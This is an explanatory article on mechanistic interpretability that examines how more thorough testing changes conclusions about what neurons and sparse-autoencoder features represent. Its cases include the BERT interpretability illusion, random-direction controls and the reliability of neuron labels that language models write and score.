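# How the depth of investigation changes verdicts about what a model component does

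## What is a verdict about a model component, and what makes an investigation deeper?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers pick out a component, meaning any part of the network that they can study by itself, and describe what it does. They might conclude that a neuron responds to years, or that certain attention heads copy repeated names. Such a conclusion is a verdict. The depth of an investigation is the amount of testing behind its verdict. Some verdicts rest on a few minutes of reading twenty example sentences and others on months of experiments, and the two kinds can disagree about the same component.

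### Components, and why they are hard to label

A neuron is the smallest component in common use. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work on tokens (words or pieces of words) and combine layers of neurons with attention heads. At each token, an attention head computes how much weight to give to each earlier token, then adds a mixture of their information to the current position.

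A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the well-studied induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. One head copies some information about each token onto the token after it, so the first "Potter" carries information about "Harry". A head in a later layer uses that information at the second "Harry" to make "Potter" more likely as the next word.

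A neuron is hard to label when it responds to more than one kind of thing. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single kind of thing.

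The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Researchers propose features as units of meaning, each one a direction in the space of activations, or a particular pattern of activity across neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also registers at about 0.3 along each neighbour's direction. This interference does little harm if the features seldom occur together. Larger networks can fit far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular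 directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The drawback is that a single neuron lies partly along many feature directions and responds to all of those features.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and it may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires on one of the four inputs, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

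Because neurons mix meanings, much recent work studies features instead, and the standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small second network rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's. The penalty on size pushes most of them to zero, so a few features from a large dictionary account for each input. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary is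 the only possible one, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use this point to argue against treating features as the model's own list of concepts.

### What a verdict asserts, and how it can change

An imaginary neuron, adapted from an example in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), has the label "years from 2000 to 2003". The label might mean only that such years activate the neuron. It might mean that the neuron's activation changes what the model writes about those years, or that the neuron has a role in an algorithm, such as holding the year while later layers add one to it.

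These claims need different evidence. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, arguing that a component's role may still be unknown even when the component matters causally, because several roles would produce the same effect. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, a label that predicts activations on new text is evidence only about what activates the component.

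For that kind of claim, two numbers measure how well a label fits. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the label on which the component is active. Recall is the share of the inputs activating the component that fit the label. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sentences, 40 mention a year from 2000 to 2003, the neuron is active on 50, and 30 sentences belong to both groups. Precision is then 30/40, or 0.75, and recall is 30/50, or 0.60. (The terms vary: Bricken and colleagues write "sensitivity" for precision and "specificity" for recall.)

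A label can have perfect precision or perfect recall and still describe a neuron poorly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active on the three pets. The label "animal" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67, and only "pet" scores 1 on both.

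Low precision is a reason to narrow a label. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them, so the label "apostrophes" is too broad. Low recall is a reason to broaden or split a label. If the year neuron also responds to 1997 and 2008, investigators broaden the label to cover nearby years. If it also responds to recipes, they split the label and call the neuron polysemantic. They overturn a verdict when nothing useful is left of it, for example when the neuron is no more active on years than on other text. Further testing can also leave a verdict unchanged.

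### Tests in order of effort

The quickest test is to read the top-activating examples, the inputs in one dataset on which the component responds most strongly. If the top twenty sentences in a news archive all contain a year from 2000 to 2003, the label is at least better than a guess. Oikarinen and colleagues show that rating such examples measures only recall, and only for the strongest responses. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) repeats the criticism that the procedure leaves out both weaker activations and inputs that fit the label but do not activate the neuron.

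Examples from the whole activation range also show the weaker responses. Bricken and colleagues examined this range for a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Of the tokens on which it was active, 81% were Arabic, compared with 0.13% of all tokens in the training data. The share was 98% where the feature was strongly active and 25% where it was barely active. The first label held up, though it fit the weakest activations less well. How much this matters is a judgement. Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to mean much, since strong ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. For the year neuron, 1997 and 2008 would appear in the middle of the range.

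Even a full range of examples comes from one collection of text. If that collection were an archive covering only 2000 to 2003, almost any year-detecting neuron would get the same label, and a second dataset, such as history books, would reveal the mistake. The apparent meaning of neuron 221 in the language model BERT did change with the dataset. For a related reason, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend never scoring a label on the data used to write it.

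Even large amounts of natural text seldom contain the cases that would show a label is wrong. Huang and colleagues work through the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "years 2000 and 2001". Suppose a scorer checks the label on five top-activating examples and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that the random five include it is about 0.5%, so the wrong label nearly always gets a perfect score. A tester who writes sentences to fit the label would put "2001" in half of them and measure a precision of 0.5. Inputs just outside the label, such as "2004", "room 2001" and "a bill for $2,001", are as useful.

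Templeton and colleagues took this approach with a feature that was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was not active on "rihgt" in an English sentence, which ruled out a general typo detector. But it was also active on division by zero and invalid arguments, which are not typos. The label therefore changed from a spelling mistake to a broad variety of errors in code.

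None of this shows that the model uses the information. To test that, investigators need to intervene by changing the component's activation during a run and observing the output. Huang and colleagues propose having the model complete "The year after 2000 is" with the neuron's activation copied from a run on "The year after 2002 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer changes from 2001 to 2003. If the answer stays at 2001, the causal claim fails for this task, though the neuron may still respond to exactly the years its label describes. The code-error feature passed a comparable test. When Templeton and colleagues set it to a high value on a correct program, the model wrote an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the bug.

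Even after an intervention, a component's role can remain unclear. The year neuron might hold the whole year or only its last digit, and a swap from 2000 to 2002 would have the same effect either way. Hu and colleagues also note that later components can partly compensate when researchers disable an attention head, so a small effect doesn't necessarily mean a small role. Tracing the weights into and out of a component helps because it shows which earlier signals drive it and what later components do with its output.

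Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons that they call curve detectors. They examined the neurons' responses to natural images, synthetic curves and rotated images, read the detection algorithm off the weights, and checked how later neurons used the result. They then built a replacement by setting its weights by hand, and it largely mimicked the original neurons. These results all fit the simple label, but the team could not rule out that the neurons also respond to some rare second stimulus, because many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

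Proofs and certificates are at the far end. A proof covers every case within its assumptions. A certificate is a test with a stopping rule and a fixed limit on the probability of asserting a false claim. Unlike the other tests, both guard against lucky passes with a guarantee. Both also require the investigator to state the claim exactly. For example, one can certify that a component is "active on at least 95% of sentences of this kind that mention a year from 2000 to 2003", but "detects years" is too vague to certify.

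### Depth has several currencies

This order follows effort, and an investigator who has done a later test has not necessarily done the earlier ones. An investigation can be deeper because it uses more examples, kinds of test, access to the model's internals, computing power or working hours. Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues used computing power instead, training their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, and found that more data made the features look sharper.

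More of one investigative resource does not always make up for a lack of another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. An investigator who can only set inputs and read outputs at that delay gains no evidence about which network is which, however many trials they run. Recording one internal unit, even with a sensor that is sometimes wrong, gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches the same odds in about four trials.

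*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, purely observational data, such as full recordings, leave the effects of interventions undetermined. Recording the year neuron on a million more sentences would therefore improve the estimates of its precision and recall without showing what happens when someone changes its activation. Conversely, a successful swap on "The year after 2000 is" is evidence about prompts of that form, and only more examples can show whether the neuron plays the same role in a news story or a train timetable.

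## Why can a neuron seem to mean one thing in one dataset and another elsewhere?

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three collections of text. Neuron 221 is in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The questions on the website Quora that activated it most strongly asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took things out of a pocket, a coat and a briefcase.

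### The random-direction control

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT adds a special token at the start of every input. They used that token's vector in the final layer as a summary of the sentence and counted each of the vector's 768 numbers as one neuron.

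They also ranked sentences along random directions. A direction is a list of 768 weights v, and a sentence with vector x gets the score v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈. A single neuron corresponds to a direction with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. A random direction gives every neuron a random weight.

Annotators then looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not how the researchers had chosen the sentences.

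| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 3 (12%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 0 | 6 (18%) |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 4 (14%) | 14 (48%) | 11 (38%) |

The patterns were about equally strong for neurons and random directions, covering an average of 6.8 and 6.9 of the ten sentences, respectively. The annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have only one.

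The gap between 80% for the neurons and 14% for the sentences drawn at random shows that ranking sentences by a neuron's activation brings similar sentences together. It doesn't show that the neuron represents a concept. Ranking sentences by an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons groups similar ones just as well, and there is no reason to expect BERT to have stored a concept in a mixture that researchers drew at random afterwards.

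A visible pattern is weak evidence that a neuron encodes a concept, because random directions also produce patterns 82% of the time. Suppose an investigator gives even odds that a neuron encodes a concept, and that every neuron that does so produces a visible pattern. Seeing a pattern then raises the probability from 50% to only 55%. If random directions produced patterns only 14% of the time, it would rise to 88%.

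*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the counts are compatible with a true difference between neurons and random directions of about 20 percentage points either way. But the inference would still be weak if the true rate for random directions were 66%, near the bottom of a 95% interval, because a pattern would raise the probability only to 60%.

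### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes: the peculiarities of each corpus, the way BERT groups similar sentences, and the annotators themselves.

The sentence vectors from the four corpora occupied different regions of a 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore of a different kind in each corpus. Choosing the corpus that activates the neuron most does not reliably show what the neuron means, because the ranges of the top-ten activations from two corpora overlapped in 38% of comparisons.

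This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why they appear at all. The researchers attribute them to local coherence. Sentences with similar content lie close together, so the ten furthest along a direction often come from the same neighbourhood. They tested this by checking whether a neuron's top sentences were as similar to one another as to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. Both scores are low, and although the difference is statistically significant overall (p = 0.0004), it is significant in only two of the four corpora when each is tested separately.

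A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. Among the Quora questions, the 1% furthest from all the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of sentences, so these outliers don't fully explain it.

Some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with individual rates ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction.

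None of this means that BERT has no meaningful directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which it could represent a concept such as mathematics:

- If the concept is global, there is a direction along which sentences about mathematics become more common, whatever the starting point.
- If it is a dataset-level concept, the direction works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
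- If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

One test for concepts that have a direction was to sort each corpus by a neuron's activation, divide it into fifths, and check whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In any one corpus, 23% to 30% of the neuron–word pairs passed, compared with the 1.7% expected if the fifths were in random order. Most of these trends did not hold in the other corpora. Only 1.9% of pairs passed in all four, though chance alone would produce almost none.

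So some neurons do track something stable across different kinds of text. The words with such trends along the most neurons were common words such as "can", "is" and "was", which are much less interesting labels than "song titles". Top-activating examples could easily miss even a real concept that is stable across datasets. A sentence usually involves several concepts, and if a direction mixes ten of them, its top ten sentences might include one example of each and show no pattern.

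### How far the result extends

The experiment covers one layer of one model and one token per sentence, though an informal look at layers 2 and 7 suggested the same illusion. Each corpus contributed at most twelve sets to any row of the table. The researchers did not intervene on the neurons, so the results do not show what BERT uses them for.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, examined 924 neurons across all twelve layers, at the position of an ordinary word. For each neuron, they adjusted an artificial input step by step until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. These inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron averaged 1.3, or about 3% of that. They conclude that single neurons do not stand for words. The comparison is harsh because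 the artificial inputs are unlike any word BERT normally receives. A neuron could fall far short of its maximum on real text and still respond to that text in a way a label can describe.

The random-direction control is older than the BERT study. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, applied it to a network that reads handwritten digits and to AlexNet, which classifies photographs. When the team compared images by eye, those furthest along random directions seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated single neurons.

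*Network Dissection* (2017) describes a way to test whether individual neurons are more meaningful than other directions in a layer's activations. The method rotates the activations so that each new unit is a random mixture of the old ones, then reverses the rotation before the next layer so that the network's output stays the same. The new units matched fewer visual concepts than the original neurons, which would not happen if all directions were equally meaningful. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account, reports that a full rotation significantly reduced the number of matches in two versions of AlexNet, each trained on a different image collection. Individual neurons can therefore be more meaningful than random mixtures of them, but researchers need to run this test on each new network to find out whether they are.

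The control also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random starting values. A language model wrote a label for each of 200 features in each SAE. A second model then used the label to guess which texts in a balanced test set activated the feature. For one common SAE design, the guesses were right 90% of the time with ordinary SAEs and 88% of the time when the feature directions had to stay near their random starting points.

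The directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees, so "near" is generous and there was room for learning. In a stricter version, the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature were set at random and kept fixed. Only about 30% of those features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time (guessing would be right 50% of the time). A high average score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions, although features with random activation patterns do look worse. Shi and colleagues add that some editing tests distinguish trained SAEs from random ones.

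### The same error in 2026

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for SAE features that mark when GPT-2 small fails at a simple task. Each of the 300 prompts names two people and describes one giving something to the other, as in "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave the keys to". The correct next word is the recipient's name, here "Anna". The model answered 239 prompts correctly and failed on 61.

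Feature 17,491, one of 24,576, was the strongest marker of failure. Its mean activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations. Its automatically written label was about cryptographic keys, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi at first supposed that the concept of cryptographic keys was interfering with the task.

Each prompt used one of eight objects, such as a drink, a book or the keys, and the feature was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts with "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45, but on only 19 of the other 255. The feature was responding to the word "keys", in a sense that its label did not cover, and was associated with failure only because the word was correlated with failure in these prompts. Without the keys prompts, the number of features significantly associated with success or failure fell from 146 to 5.

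Further tests also went against the explanation that a single feature caused the failures. Setting feature 17,491 to zero did not help the model, whose correct answers on the keys prompts went from 3 to 2. When the researchers generated four new sets of prompts, the model still failed on at least 75% of the keys prompts in each, but feature 17,491 was never again the strongest marker. This change is less surprising given that the top ten features in the original run all had a d above 2.6. The cause could still lie in several features together or in an earlier layer, which the test did not cover.

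Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) report a similar reversal for a financial model in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*. They studied a six-layer Mamba that they had trained on about 21 years of daily stock data. Mamba is a type of network that carries a running summary of its input forward instead of using attention. An earlier version of their work reported that the model's SAE features became more specialised from layer to layer, going from 251 polysemantic features in layer 1 to 66 monosemantic ones in layer 5. "Monosemantic" here means only that a feature is active mainly in one kind of market (rising, falling or sideways). The earlier version also reported that the features identified the kind of market almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 1.00.

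Both results came from the experimental set-up. An algorithm had classified each day's market using quantities that overlapped with the model's inputs, and training had also rewarded the model for predicting those classifications. Roy and colleagues removed three overlapping inputs and the extra training goal, and corrected the list of companies so that it matched each date. The F1 score fell to 0.398, barely above the 0.364 from an SAE on a Mamba with random, untrained weights. The untrained network serves the same purpose as the random directions in the BERT study. A simple statistical model working directly from the inputs scored 0.435.

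The trend towards monosemantic features also disappeared. Nearly every feature in every layer was about equally active in all three kinds of market, and no layer had more than one monosemantic feature. Roy and colleagues withdrew the claim. They attribute the earlier trend to the overlapping data, the extra training goal and the cut-offs they had used to sort features into categories, but did not separate the three effects. They did test the overlap and the training goal separately for the perfect F1 score, and either one alone gave a score of only about 0.40.

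The original findings had passed tests on held-out periods because the same overlap was present in every period. However, this model had no skill at predicting stock returns, so the study is weak evidence about Mamba models that perform well.

### The sentiment neuron

Closer study can also overturn a strong claim about a neuron without overturning the neuron's label. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative. On IMDB film reviews, this unit alone gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that the unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative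 value, the network tended to write reviews with that sentiment.

But the gap measures only what the other units add to the sentiment unit, so it would be just as small if they duplicated its information. Testing for duplication requires removing the unit, as Donnelly and Roegiest did in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. When they trained new classifiers without it, accuracy on IMDB fell only from 92.28% to 91.77%. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of short film reviews, accuracy rose from 91.76% to 91.87%. On the same reviews, classifiers using 100 randomly chosen units usually beat one using the sentiment unit alone.

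A single unit that can rival a hundred others is still remarkable. Donnelly and Roegiest also found a strong sentiment unit when they retrained the network from scratch, though with positive and negative reversed. The unit's label is therefore still sound, as is the evidence that the unit influences what the network writes, but the claim that the network keeps nearly all its information about sentiment in one place was wrong.

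Donnelly and Roegiest then added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each short review. The accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. The longer IMDB reviews needed ten added words for a similar drop. This test shows how strongly the last few words can affect the network's summary of a review, but it does not isolate the sentiment unit. Both studies report the unit's own accuracy only on reviews, so neither tested the label "sentiment" with the kind of change in corpus that undermined the labels for neuron 221. Radford and colleagues warned that a network trained on product reviews may represent other kinds of text poorly.

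## How reliable are labels written and scored by language models?

GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons, and large SAEs have millions of features. Nobody can read examples for all of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore had GPT-4 write and then score a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Most evaluations of SAE features now use some version of this method, so a flaw in the scores would affect verdicts about many components.

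### How the pipeline works

The method has four steps, as Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it:

1. Researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts, record a neuron's activation on every token, and keep the 20 texts that activate it most strongly.
2. GPT-4, as the explainer, reads texts from this group with the activations marked and writes a short label.
3. GPT-4, as the simulator, gets the label and some text without the activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron responds to each token.
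4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and near 0 if the predictions are useless.

Strong activations influence a correlation the most. Suppose a neuron's real activations on six tokens are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, and the simulator, using the label, predicts 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.88, even though the simulator predicted no activation on one of the two active tokens.

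The score also depends on which texts are used to compute it. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain almost no activations to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mix of top-activating and random texts.

The researchers also considered a causal score, which measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed when they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions during a run. A score of 1 means the output didn't change, and 0 means the predictions did no better than holding the neuron at its average. This test took too much compute to use widely, but the correlation between predicted and actual activations seemed a reasonable substitute, and human judges preferred the labels with higher correlations.

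Most labels scored poorly. In layer 10, the average top-and-random score was 0.147. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports more than 1,000 neurons whose labels scored at least 0.8. It describes these labels as accounting for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour, a narrower claim than that they cover everything the neuron responds to. The paper's list of contributions also credits one team member with first noticing that the labels tended to be too broad.

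### A closer test of 300 high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8 and tested whether each was active on all the text that fitted its label and on no other text.

To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and write a sentence containing each. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the sentences were valid, and they left out the wrong or ambiguous ones.

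The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as detecting four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003.

These labels still contain real information. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons, the F1 score was 0.00. Their test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero as active. This lowers recall by including weak, perhaps unimportant responses. But it can only raise precision, since it makes a neuron more likely to count as active on text that fits its label. The strict rule therefore doesn't explain why precision was only 0.64.

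Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between GPT-4's score and the F1 score was −0.1. Labels scoring 0.95 were thus no more accurate, on average, than labels scoring 0.82. The sample had no labels scoring below 0.8, and correlations tend to be weaker in a narrow range, so the score may still be useful over its whole range.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. They chose concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, which appear in about 80,000 of the labels, and tasks that depend on them, such as naming a country's capital. They copied the activations of a group of neurons from one prompt to another and counted how often the answer changed accordingly. In each layer, they picked the neurons in three ways: at random, by the scores of labels that mentioned the concept, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept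 in the test prompts.

On most tasks, the neurons picked by label had no more effect than those picked at random. On numbers, they had somewhat more. Neurons picked by their activations had far more effect on every task, and in the first layer the top 20% accounted for about 80% of the whole layer's effect. Picking by activations had an advantage because it used activations from the test prompts. But the results show that much smaller groups of influential neurons existed and that picking by label did not find them.

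The weak causal results are only partly due to the labels. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect, so even a perfect label for one neuron might fail this test. A label also describes only what activates a neuron. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that responds to full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help it count sentences.

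Vague wording also makes labels hard to test. More than 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". If a label reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether the neuron should respond to "mozzarella" or "lasagne", so the measured precision depends on how the tester interprets the label.

### Why a half-wrong label can get a perfect score

A label can score high and still have low precision. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". Its top-and-random score is based on five top-activating texts and five random ones, and only a random text containing "2001" can reveal the error.

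If a fraction f of the corpus contains "2001", the chance that five random texts include at least one such counterexample is 1 − (1 − f)⁵, or about 5f when f is small. Even if one text in a hundred contains "2001", the test misses the error 95% of the time.

Even drawing a counterexample may not help much. If one of the random texts contains "2001" and the simulator predicts the same activation for it as for the five mentions of "2000", then five of its six predictions of high activation across the ten texts are right. The correlation falls only to about 0.91, so the label still passes the 0.8 mark.

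Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness by experiment in an image classifier. They started with correct records of which pictures show a concept, corrupted them, and checked whether each score fell. When they removed the concept from the records of some pictures that showed it, the top-and-random correlation fell in 95% of cases for one layer and 83% for another. When they added the concept to the records of pictures that did not show it, the correlation fell in only 49% and 51% of cases. A top-and-random score therefore does little to detect labels that are too broad. A correlation over the whole dataset fell in at least 99% of cases in both tests.

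Computing that full correlation requires someone to judge every picture. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that this would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label, with three human raters per picture, and describes a cheaper method. The method samples pictures at random, but favours those that an image model that needs little compute rates as likely to show the concept, even if the neuron is inactive on them. The calculation then gives less weight to pictures that were more likely to be picked, so the result still estimates the correlation for the whole dataset. A top-and-random score also favours certain inputs, but doesn't correct for this.

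Human raters also make mistakes, at a rate of about 13% in this study, so when a concept is rare, most of the pictures they mark can be wrong. If 10 of 1,000 pictures show a lizard, a rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 others. Only 6% of the marked pictures would show a lizard. Even if three raters independently marked the same picture, the probability that it showed a lizard would be only about 75%. The method therefore combines the ratings with an estimate of how common the concept is. The project page for *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the two techniques together cut the cost by a factor of about 40.

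In the resulting comparison of labels for neurons in image classifiers, the best method described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". It did better than recent methods in which a language model writes the label.

### Detection, fuzzing and the choice of examples

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced simulation with simpler questions. An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they argue that predicting when it is active matters more than predicting its exact strength. They use two main scores:

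- In **detection**, a language model reads the label and a set of texts, and decides which texts activate the feature.
- In **fuzzing**, some tokens in each text are highlighted, and the model decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. They can also disagree in a useful way. If a feature responds to "the" only in legal documents but has the label "the word 'the'", fuzzing would give the label a high score, because the highlighted word is "the" whenever the feature is active. Detection would give it a low score, because almost every text contains "the", whether or not the feature is active.

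Detection can still miss rare counterexamples. EleutherAI, a research group, discusses a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, and "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Few random texts contain "stop" at all, so a detection test with random texts would rarely show that the second label is too broad. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to choose the texts on which a feature is inactive.

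The choice of examples also affects what the explainer writes. For more than 500 features, Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from top-activating examples, random activating examples, and examples spread evenly over ten activation levels. They scored every label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each level, and 100 that did not.

Labels written from top examples were concise and good at ruling out texts on which the feature was inactive, but they missed more of the texts that activated it, especially those that activated it weakly. Labels written from the whole range covered more of the feature's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be informative. A score based only on top examples would have hidden this difference, because it would have tested each label on the kind of text the explainer had written it for.

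To see whether the scores agree with human judgement, the team had people rate how well 81 labels described about 700 texts. The scores' correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, where 1 means an identical ranking. This is moderate agreement, but the raters only judged whether a label fitted the texts they were shown, and did not look for texts that fitted the label but left the feature inactive.

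### Separating different kinds of failure

A single score does not reveal why a label failed. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four measures instead:

| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A language model writes texts that fit the label. Do they activate the component more than random texts do? | The label is wrong or not specific enough |
| Responsiveness | A language model rates natural texts. Do those that fit the label activate the component more than those that don't? | The component hardly distinguishes the concept from other text |
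| Purity | Using the same ratings, do the strongest activations occur only on texts that fit the label? | The component also responds to other things |
| Faithfulness | Researchers change the component's activation. Does the concept appear more often in the model's output? | The component does not promote the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness compare pairs of texts, one that fits the label and one that doesn't. If the fitting text has the higher activation in 90% of pairs, the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1, or 0.8. Purity uses a ranking of texts from the strongest activation to the weakest. If only the first, second and fourth texts fit the label, the shares of fitting texts from the top of the ranking to each of those positions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. Purity is the average of these shares, 0.92.

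One feature responded to the idiom "under someone's belt" but had the label "belt". Its purity was high because the texts that activated it mentioned a belt. Its clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts produced sentences about clothing, so the label needs narrowing. Another feature's label captured its main concept, but its low purity showed that the feature was polysemantic and that the label described only part of what it does.

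Puri and colleagues also compared their measures with simulation scores for neurons in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. The 10% with the best simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. This comparison was not limited to labels with high scores, so it partly addresses that limitation of the −0.1 correlation. However, the labels came from an explainer that its developers had trained on high-scoring labels, so it may have learned to write labels that suit the simulation score in particular.

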